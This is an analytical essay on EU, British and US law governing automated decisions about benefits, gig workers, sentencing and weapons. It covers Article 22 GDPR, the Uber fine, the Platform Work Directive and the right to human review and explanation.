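The caseworker who confirms three hundred flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has ninety seconds for each and speaks to none of the claimants. A court would probably treat his decisions as fully automated, as the Dutch appeal court did with those reviewed by the staff in Kraków. It would probably accept that a colleague who rings the employer to check the wages is making a decision. Many real reviewers fall between these two, and one Dutch appeal court's ruling on particular drivers cannot settle how much examination is enough in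 the rest of the EU.

The Amsterdam judges looked at what the reviewers did, whereas the Court of Justice in SCHUFA looked at how much weight the score had in the result. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. A loan officer who studies every file for an hour but always ends up agreeing with the score is reviewing the files, yet under SCHUFA the score may still count as the decision. A caseworker who reverses half of all flags at random does not draw strongly on the score, but he is not reviewing the cases either.

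The other two rulings show why it can matter whether a decision counts as automated, even to people who don't want it undone. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, recounts that six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems for matching, pricing and ratings affected their work, and that drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, had brought a similar case. The court ordered both companies to hand over certain personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decision-making. Drivers are entitled to the meaningful information only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the court had to apply the Article 22 test to routine operations as well as to dismissals. It accepted, for instance, that the way Uber's software allocates rides can affect drivers significantly, because their income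 depends on it.

### The fine against Uber

A much larger case about Uber had already begun in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers' grievances included the information Uber gave them, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform temporarily or permanently. The Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation, with the CNIL's cooperation, because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam.

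The Dutch authority dealt with the grievances separately. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 over the automated decisions. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this is the second-largest GDPR penalty so far, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

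The authority objected to two practices. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority classed all these deactivations as automated individual decisions because no human took part in them. The authority found the effects significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot carry passengers and earns nothing. Monique Verdier, its deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such consequences.

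Sterling dates the incidents to 2018 to 2022, while DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives 2020 to 2022.

Uber rejects the decision and has said it will appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also disputed the finding about low ratings, saying that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews quoted the company as saying only that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, a much weaker claim because it is compatible with everything the authority found. If Uber did say "never", the appeal will have to settle whether anybody looked at the ratings cases before those drivers lost their accounts.

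The company argues that the fraud suspensions were short and that a person became involved before anything permanent happened, but it does not claim that a person took part in the suspensions themselves. A suspension and a later dismissal are separate decisions, so having a reviewer consider the dismissal does not make the suspension any less automatic. The length of a suspension does affect whether its effects were significant. A few hours offline on a quiet morning may not be significant, but a week without income is hard to describe as minor for someone who has to pay for a car.

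Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. But that count of drivers covers a single year and leaves out everyone Uber's systems suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver, which fits how the GDPR caps fines for large companies. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn such fines some years later. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

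The fine, though large, clarifies the meaning of "solely" less than the Amsterdam ruling does, because the Dutch authority found no human involvement at all, which is the easy case. A company that takes the decision as a warning could have an employee approve each suspension, and the dispute would again be about what that employee must do for the suspension not to count as solely automated.

### Britain and California

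Other legislators have tried to answer this question in legislation. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions that have applied since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may also issue regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide, without a new act of Parliament, whether the ninety-second review counts.

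The trigger is much like the one that European judges and regulators arrived at by interpretation, but Britain changed what follows from it. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, rather than forbidding them unless an exception applies. The organisation's safeguards must include informing the person and letting her obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A British agency that compares wage records could therefore stop payments automatically without a specific law authorising this, though it would still need a lawful basis for using the data. An agency that assesses disability benefits would find this harder, because it can hardly avoid using medical information.

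For most decisions, Britain has moved from a limited ban on fully automated decisions to a right to contest them. The woman whose payments stopped could still have a person look at her case, but only if she asked.

In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A business is exempt from the rules only if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

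California's test is stricter than it may look. The official who clicked "approve" after thirty seconds had authority and may have known how to read a fraud score, but she had not analysed anything, so a business that relied on someone like her would still be taking automated decisions. The test does not depend on how often the reviewer departs from the score. An earlier draft of the rules would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that serves as a key factor in it. That provision would have brought California close to SCHUFA, but the agency dropped it in 2025, so the rules do not cover a Californian lender whose staff examine each file before following the score.

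| | EU | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies and companies | Businesses above certain thresholds |
| Human involvement that avoids the rule | More than a token gesture, according to regulators and the Amsterdam court | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define further | Knowledge, analysis and authority |
| A significant, solely automated decision is | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, less freely with sensitive data | Allowed with notice and, subject to exceptions, a chance to opt out |

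California's rules would not help the claimant, because they do not bind government agencies. They would apply to a company that suspends its drivers by computer, because the regulations count suspending independent contractors as a significant decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule as well, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several digital laws at once. Under the Commission's version of Article 22, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" but only under one of the same three exceptions. This would remove the wording, present in EU law since 1995, that gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. On its own, the change might have little effect, because the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

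The change to the contract exception matters more. At present the exception covers an automated decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The Working Party said in its guidelines that a company cannot rely on the exception if it has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. It accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A small lender with ten applications a week and two loan officers would struggle to show such a need.

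Under the Commission's proposal, a lender could fully automate a decision that is necessary for the contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that a company may automate a decision even though a human could take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. The lender would therefore have to compare automated methods with each other, but not with its loan officers. It is not clear what the word "necessary" would still require.

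Uber has contracts with its drivers, so such a change would have given it a better argument for suspending them automatically. Uber would still have had to give them the safeguards, including access to a person afterwards.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first resisted the Commission's change. In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council circulated a draft without it. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on netzpolitik.org, the governments wanted to strike the proposal and keep fully automated decisions forbidden. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure for Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

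The victory was partial, because the compromise that the presidency had written by April kept a concession to companies. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this version kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and what the presidency called the rights-based nature of the current article. But the accompanying recital brought back the concession that would matter most in practice, which is that a company relying on a contract need not show that only a machine could have taken the decision. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not bind by themselves. Even so, a lender in court would certainly quote this one, and judges deciding what "necessary" means would find only the word itself in the article to set against it.

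Governments were due to agree on a common position at the end of June, but *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarise the changes on pseudonymised data, research, cookies and the reporting of data breaches. Neither mentions Article 22, so it is unclear from them whether the April compromise survived into the final position.

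The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by 10 November, when Lewis Silkin published its summary. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments for their effect on privacy. Parliament must agree its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification bills by the end of 2027. The existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime.

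Another part of the same bill could affect automated decisions without changing Article 22. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. According to netzpolitik.org, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They argue that workers would find it harder to achieve the same results, because an employer could object that the workers were only collecting evidence for a dispute. Under the Council's narrower version, Lewis Silkin explains, an organisation would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The difference matters to anyone who suspects that nobody reviewed her case, because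 the organisation that made the decision usually holds the records that would prove it.

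## Decisions that only a person may take

Article 22 lets an organisation with a valid exception have a computer decide first and offer the affected person human intervention afterwards. For a few kinds of decision, some legislators instead want a person to decide from the start, even if nobody would have complained. They seldom make clear whether they want to protect dignity, make someone responsible or prevent errors, though the reason determines when the rule could be repealed. A rule meant only to prevent errors could be repealed once machines made fewer than people, and one meant to make someone responsible could be repealed once somebody could fairly answer for the machine's decision. A rule meant to protect dignity would still be needed after both changes, because it rests on the recognition that one person owes another.

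### Scores in the courtroom

Since 1978, French law has limited the use of automated processing more strictly for judges than for other decision-makers. Under CNIL's *Loi n° 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978* (1978), a text of the act with amendments up to 2011, a court decision that involves appraising someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, while any other decision with legal effects may not be based *solely* on such processing.

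An official may therefore weigh a program's assessment of a claimant against other evidence before deciding. But on the natural reading, a judge may not base any part of a burglar's sentence on a program's estimate of how impulsive he is, even if she studies the rest of the file carefully.

Parliament kept the ban when it revised the act in 2018. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, proposed the same wording for a chapter on criminal justice, and the committee adopted it. The ban also came up in the Assemblée nationale in connection with "predictive" justice, which uses software to estimate how a court will rule based on past judgments. But the ban doesn't cover much of that software. For example, a judge may consult a program that estimates the damages for a broken leg, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's personality.

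The commission behind the act had said that letting a machine assess human situations would be an abdication, which is mainly an argument about responsibility. Fear of error can't be the only reason for the ban, since it has no exception for accurate software.

American courts have allowed what the French act forbids. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. The judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The scores rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

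Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret, that they described groups rather than him, and that the program wrongly took account of his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score when deciding whether a defendant can live safely under supervision outside prison, but it may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include warnings about the secret method, the reliance on group data and the concern that such programs rate too many minority defendants as high risk.

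It is hard to say what "determinative" excludes. If a judge finds the other evidence evenly balanced between probation and prison, even a score she gives little weight will decide the sentence. If a score is acceptable only when the sentence would have been the same without it, she has no reason to read it. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have believed this, but nobody could test it. The French rule avoids the problem by keeping the score out of the reasoning, but the judge then loses any useful information it contains. The Wisconsin court was worried about error, as its warnings show. It also wanted the defendant to be treated as an individual, a concern closer to dignity.

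The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more permissive than the French rule. It allows AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but classes them as high-risk, so their makers and users will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. According to the preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The binding articles contain no general ban on AI judges, but they do forbid using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

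### Whether the rule should apply

Arguments from responsibility and dignity also apply outside courts, so defenders of human judges often add an argument about law. Aristotle observed that laws are general and that legislators cannot foresee every case. He thought that when a law would produce a result its makers would have rejected, a judge should correct it as they would have.

An American example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer, a teenager, poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will in Elmer's favour. The will was valid, and New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, reasoning that nobody should profit from his own crime. Two judges dissented and would have applied the law as it stood.

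A system that only applied the written rules would have given Elmer the farm. Today a language model could probably suggest the exception, so the argument can't depend on machines being unable to notice one. A better argument is that a court that sets aside the plain words of a statute takes authority that normally belongs to elected legislators, and somebody should have to take responsibility for that choice and defend it in public.

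But hardly any cases are like Elmer's. If a driver parked for two hours in a one-hour space, nobody needs to consider whether the parking law should apply to him, and a judge would only add delay. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act follows this reasoning. It permits a fully automated administrative act if a law authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for assessment. An agency could charge a fixed fee automatically, but a person would have to decide whether a family's hardship is "exceptional".

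Someone may have to look at a case to know whether it is routine. On paper, Elmer was an heir under a valid will. The woman in the benefit case had undeclared wages under her insurance number, which looked like routine fraud. An agency can reduce the danger by automating only decisions that favour the person. The older French text did something similar. It did not count a decision as resting solely on automated processing if the decision gave the person what he had asked for. But people whom the system wrongly favours seldom complain, and those mistakes harm somebody else.

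In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld a law that let public bodies make individual decisions solely by algorithm. Opponents had argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess each person's situation. The council upheld the law because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the public body had set in advance. The body must also tell the person that an algorithm was used and, on request, explain how it works. If it can't explain this without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Decisions made solely by algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records, and an official who hears an administrative appeal may not rely solely on an algorithm.

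The council itself added that whoever is in charge of the system must control it and any changes to it well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated her case. Public bodies therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

The council's ban on self-learning systems that decide alone is close to Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning after their makers have lost control of them. A benefit agency could not let a fraud model retrain itself every month and stop payments by itself. The agency might avoid the ban by freezing the model and approving each new version. But if the model is a neural network, the agency would still struggle to explain the model's result in detail or to show that it had set the criteria in advance. The council wanted someone to be answerable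 for the decision, though it did not require the official who explains the decision to have examined the file.

### Losing work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get their work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under the directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much, "shall be taken by a human being".

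Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Consent isn't accepted because, according to the directive's preamble, workers often can't refuse without harming their position. The temporary suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would break the new rule even if Uber could show they were necessary under its contracts with drivers.

The directive's stated reason for requiring a person to make these decisions is their "serious impact". That justifies deciding carefully, but it doesn't explain why a person must decide, since a careful machine might do better. Other parts of the directive suggest that legislators mainly wanted someone who could answer to the worker. They noted that platform workers may have no direct contact with a human manager. They gave workers a contact person to discuss a decision with, written reasons no later than the day a suspension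 or similar decision takes effect, and a right to have the decision reviewed, with an answer within two weeks. They also required platforms to give the staff who oversee their systems the authority to override automated decisions, and protected those staff from punishment for doing their job.

The rule covers some cases that need little judgement. If a driver's licence expires at midnight, software could suspend his account and restore it when he uploads a new licence, but under the directive an employee has to suspend it. A platform also needs someone on duty to suspend a driver's account if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning.

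It is less clear how the rule applies to software that assigns work. The preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Suppose an app offers a courier fewer deliveries after two bad ratings. If this is a restriction, a person must decide on every such adjustment, and platforms make them constantly. If it isn't, a platform could leave the courier with almost no work without ever suspending him.

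Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until they do, workers generally cannot rely on it against a private company. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, though about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, which can fine them. Some new laws may also weaken existing protection. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), a trade union researcher warns that the Czech version could become a covert way to cut workers' rights in other sectors.

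Human Rights Watch describes the directive as a ban on "firing by algorithm", but national wording could weaken the ban. While Estonia's law was still a draft, an official told the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti that a person would have to *take part* in decisions to dismiss a worker, block an account or limit payments. If a platform broke this rule, the worker could demand a review (*Платформы довольны*, 2026). A person can take part in a decision without being the one who makes it, and if a review is the only remedy, the ban becomes a right to contest automated decisions. Bolt and Wolt, two large platforms, welcomed Estonia's minimal approach.

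California has adopted a weaker rule that covers more workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 but signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. In a California Senate press release, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said it was needed because workers lacked safeguards against harm, which suggests more concern about error and abuse than about dignity. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers that rely *primarily* on a system's output must also direct a person to corroborate the decision. They may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the worker that the system was the main basis for the decision and that a person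 checked it.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for scanning too few parcels, but her scanner misses one in four. The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the recommendation. He sees that her score matches the scanner records and confirms the dismissal. This check would have caught an arithmetic error, but he could discover the broken scanner only by talking to her or watching her work. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, required him to investigate independently, which would have given her a better chance of keeping her job.

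The statute does not define "primarily relies", as a law firm's guide in the National Law Review points out. An employer could say that the score only drew its attention to the packer and that her supervisor's opinion decided the matter. If a court agreed, the employer would not owe her corroboration or notice. This argument is harder to make because the law places the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used a system to make the decision. But if the employer never sends a notice, the packer may not know that it used one.

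Enforcement is weaker still. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages. Workers may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, but according to another article in the National Law Review, they cannot claim lost wages under the act. The final text contains no exemption for gig workers, although the same article mentions one. However, its main rule protects only employees and no longer mentions deactivation, so a driver who counts as a contractor probably gains nothing. A union can also waive the act in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. This waiver suggests that legislators did not think dismissal by machine violated human dignity, because they would probably not have let anyone bargain away a protection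 against such a violation.

### Being killed

Defenders of a ban on autonomous weapons appeal to dignity much more openly. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates such a weapon may not know whom it will hit, or when.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the best-known case against autonomous weapons in a 2013 report and later essays. He accepted that they might one day follow the laws of war and even save lives overall, but he doubted that a machine should decide whom to kill. In his view, a decision to end someone's life should involve a person who understands what a life is and has considered whether taking this one is justified. A machine only matches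 sensor data to a description of a target, so it treats the person it kills as an object, much as in Dürig's formula. Heyns added that the victim faces no person whose humanity he could appeal to.

Soldiers sometimes hold their fire because they recognize a target's humanity. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found that he could not shoot, and the corporal beside him also refused, whereas an autonomous rifle with the same target would have fired.

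Critics such as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher object that victims of human attacks fare no better than victims of autonomous weapons. A man killed by artillery cannot appeal to a gunner twenty kilometres away who has never seen him. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers used machetes on neighbours they knew by name, and nobody would say that the victims died with more dignity because a human chose them. Dignity also matters for the civilians whom a more discriminating weapon would have spared.

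Heyns's defenders can answer that the killers in Rwanda failed in a duty they could have fulfilled, like the caseworker who confirms flags without reading them. But this answer shifts the argument from what the victim suffers to Sparrow's demand that somebody be responsible for each death in war. On its own, the argument from dignity keeps most of its force where a human attacker would have seen the target as an individual, as Lussu did or as a soldier at a checkpoint does. It has little force against replacing one long-range missile with another.

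The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Unpredictable weapons raise problems of error and responsibility, which better engineering might reduce. A ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never missed, so it needs a further reason, and Heyns's is the most obvious one. Such a ban would still allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

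No treaty contains either prohibition. In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva after more than ten years of talks to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, one objection can block a proposal. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. For now, the general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty reserves the decision to kill for a person.

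### Where a line could run

A judge, a delivery platform and an army all hold far more power than the person they act against, and each can take away something that is hard to get back. But under existing rules, the right to a human decision does not depend on how serious the harm is. The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles a courier to a human decision before an app suspends him for an afternoon, while a French agency that meets the Constitutional Council's conditions may stop a family's only income without one. Political history explains this difference better than any principle does. Unlike people on benefits, platform workers had unions and an employment directive to which legislators could attach a rule.

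A more principled line would depend on whether the decision-maker has to judge what someone did or deserves, rather than check a fact or apply a fixed rule, and whether a later review could repair most of the damage. Under this test, a human should decide whether to impose a long prison sentence or attack a person, because both decisions require such judgement and a review could not repair most of the damage. A human need not decide on an expired licence, which requires no judgement of the driver, or a parking fine, which the authority can refund. Dismissal for alleged fraud requires judgement, but back pay can repair part of the harm, so the case for a human decision is weaker if the platform pays the worker while he waits for a review.

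By this standard, a person should have decided whether to stop payments to the woman in the benefit case. The agency accused her of cheating, and a review after the rent was due might have come too late to save her home.

Huq also leaves morally charged judgements to people, but only until machines can make them well. A permanent rule reserving these judgements for people must therefore be based on responsibility or dignity. The argument from responsibility applies in all three fields and requires fewer disputed claims about what machines lack. The argument from dignity adds most when a decision condemns a person or ends a life.

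Legislators would still have to turn such a line into a list of decisions, and any list will include some that need no judgement, such as the expired licence. The alternative is to let each organisation judge which of its own decisions require a person, but a platform with ten thousand couriers would have a strong incentive to call its dismissals routine.

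## How an affected person obtains human review

If the law lets a computer stop a woman's benefit, she has to find a person to reconsider the decision afterwards. She must learn that a machine decided, find out why, and ask for a review. Her request must reach someone who can change the result and who will look at the evidence afresh. If the reviewer turns her down, she needs the reasons before she can sensibly go to court. People can drop out at every step, sometimes because they never learn that there is another step.

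In Europe, the right to human review rests mainly on Article 22(3) of the GDPR. When an automated decision is made under a contract or with consent, the affected person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A benefit agency instead acts under a statute, which must contain its own safeguards. The GDPR's preamble recommends the three Article 22(3) safeguards for every permitted automated decision, along with an explanation of the decision.

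### Learning that a machine decided

The GDPR requires the agency to tell people that it makes automated decisions, but the agency can do this in advance. A paragraph in the privacy notice the woman received when she first applied, perhaps four years ago, may be enough. The regulation does not expressly require the agency to mention automation in the letter about her stopped payments. If the letter mentions only undeclared income, she may assume that an official has checked the finding and look for the mistake in her own papers.

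Many people would not know to ask for human review. In a survey for the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention (PPC Land, *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, 2026).

It is hard to measure how many people use the right to human review and how many succeed, because the GDPR, its British counterpart and Colorado's new law do not require organisations to publish either number. Ordinary benefit appeals offer a rough comparison. For years, British tribunals have ruled for the claimant in well over half of the disability benefit cases they heard, most of which concerned decisions by officials. But those claimants had already been through an internal review and kept going, so their success rate is weak evidence about the people who gave up.

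### What the agency has to explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an affected person who suspects that a computer made the decision can ask the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judges required an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

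A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough. The judges also ruled out handing over a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation, because few customers could use either. They suggested that a company might instead explain how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

In the benefit case, the agency could write that a named employer had reported wages under the woman's insurance number, and that without this entry her score would have been too low to stop her payments. She could answer that at once. But the agency might also truthfully write that her score would have been too low if she had not moved house last year. This would be useless to her because it leaves out the wages. The usefulness of such an explanation therefore depends on which change the organisation chooses to mention. The court also requires that people be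 able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used, and this limits that choice.

A company may not withhold part of the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must submit the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This process protects the customer, but it is slow. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer better information, but the Court of Justice did not explain what the company had to provide until more than five years later.

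Claimants have little time to object. In Germany, for example, people usually have one month to object to a benefit decision, and the agency also has one month to answer a request for information. A claimant who waits for the explanation may therefore miss the deadline. It is safer to object and request the explanation on the same day, but claimants need to be told this.

Some systems may be impossible to explain in the way the Court of Justice requires. The Dutch authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the draft suggests that lawful automated decisions may be practically impossible with an opaque large language model. The article advises businesses to explain what they can, such as the data,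 the model version and how they validated it. Those details describe the system in general, but the court requires an explanation of the procedure applied to the particular person. Asking the model for its reasons would not solve the problem, because it can produce a plausible justification that does not match how it reached the result.

The Dutch text is a draft for consultation, and other regulators may be more lenient. If the draft is adopted as written, an agency would have to either use a model it can explain or have an official make the decision.

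This right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the Act's high-risk uses, including assessing claims for essential public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They could use Article 86 against an official who approved a refusal in thirty seconds, but it does not entitle them to a new decision. It probably does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, because the Act generally does not treat such software as AI.

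The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Legislators have since postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as reported in the National Law Review. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in a later chapter than those requirements, on monitoring and enforcement. A claimant could argue that she can already use it. An agency could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so she may have to wait until December 2027.

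### A reviewer with the power to change it

The GDPR does not define human intervention. The Article 29 Working Party wanted much the same from a reviewer as from a person whose involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. It added that the reviewer should consider any information the affected person provides.

The woman's own statement may be the first new evidence in her case. A reviewer who only compares her score with the wage records will find nothing wrong. The reviewer also has to take seriously her claim that she never worked in that town, and call the employer. Her right to state her view therefore gives her little protection unless the reviewer must investigate what she says.

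Article 22(3) does not require the reviewer to be independent. The caseworker who runs the system could review its decisions, and so could a colleague who would embarrass the caseworker by reversing them. The agency must tell the person within a month what it has done about her request, though it can extend this deadline in complex cases. Article 22(3) does not expressly require it to give reasons for the result. Administrative law in most European countries requires public bodies to give reasons, but a private lender might write only that an employee has looked at the application again and the refusal stands. The applicant then can't tell whether anyone read her letter.

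She can still go to court, where a judge may find that the agency broke the GDPR and award her compensation. That would not necessarily settle whether she was entitled to her benefit. To get her payments back, she normally has to use the separate appeal procedure for benefits, which has its own deadline. She could also complain to the data protection authority for free, but this may take years. A 2020 complaint by French Uber drivers led to a fine over automated decisions only in August 2026.

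### Britain and Colorado

Britain now allows more automated decisions than the EU but has kept similar safeguards for the people affected. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation must give a person information about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. This duty applies however much a review costs. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber's suspensions would not necessarily have been lawful under the looser British rules, because organisations still have to put these safeguards in place.

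Colorado's law describes a good review in more detail but imposes a weaker duty to provide one. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires a reviewer to have the authority to override the decision, receive training, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its result. A reviewer who met this standard would probably find the mistaken wages, but a company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

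| | Britain | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Significant decisions that a system materially influences, even if a person decides |
| Information after an unfavourable decision | Information about the decision | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | Required on request | Required on request as far as commercially reasonable |
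| Who can enforce the rules | The data protection regulator, and affected people in court | The state's attorney general |

Colorado's condition matters because companies often automate decisions to avoid paying people to make them. If software rejects 50,000 job applicants and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every rejection would take almost 17,000 hours, which the employer could easily call unreasonable. If only 5 per cent of the applicants ask for a review, the work would take 833 hours, or about five months for one person. The employer would then have a much weaker argument, though it could still say that it has nobody qualified.

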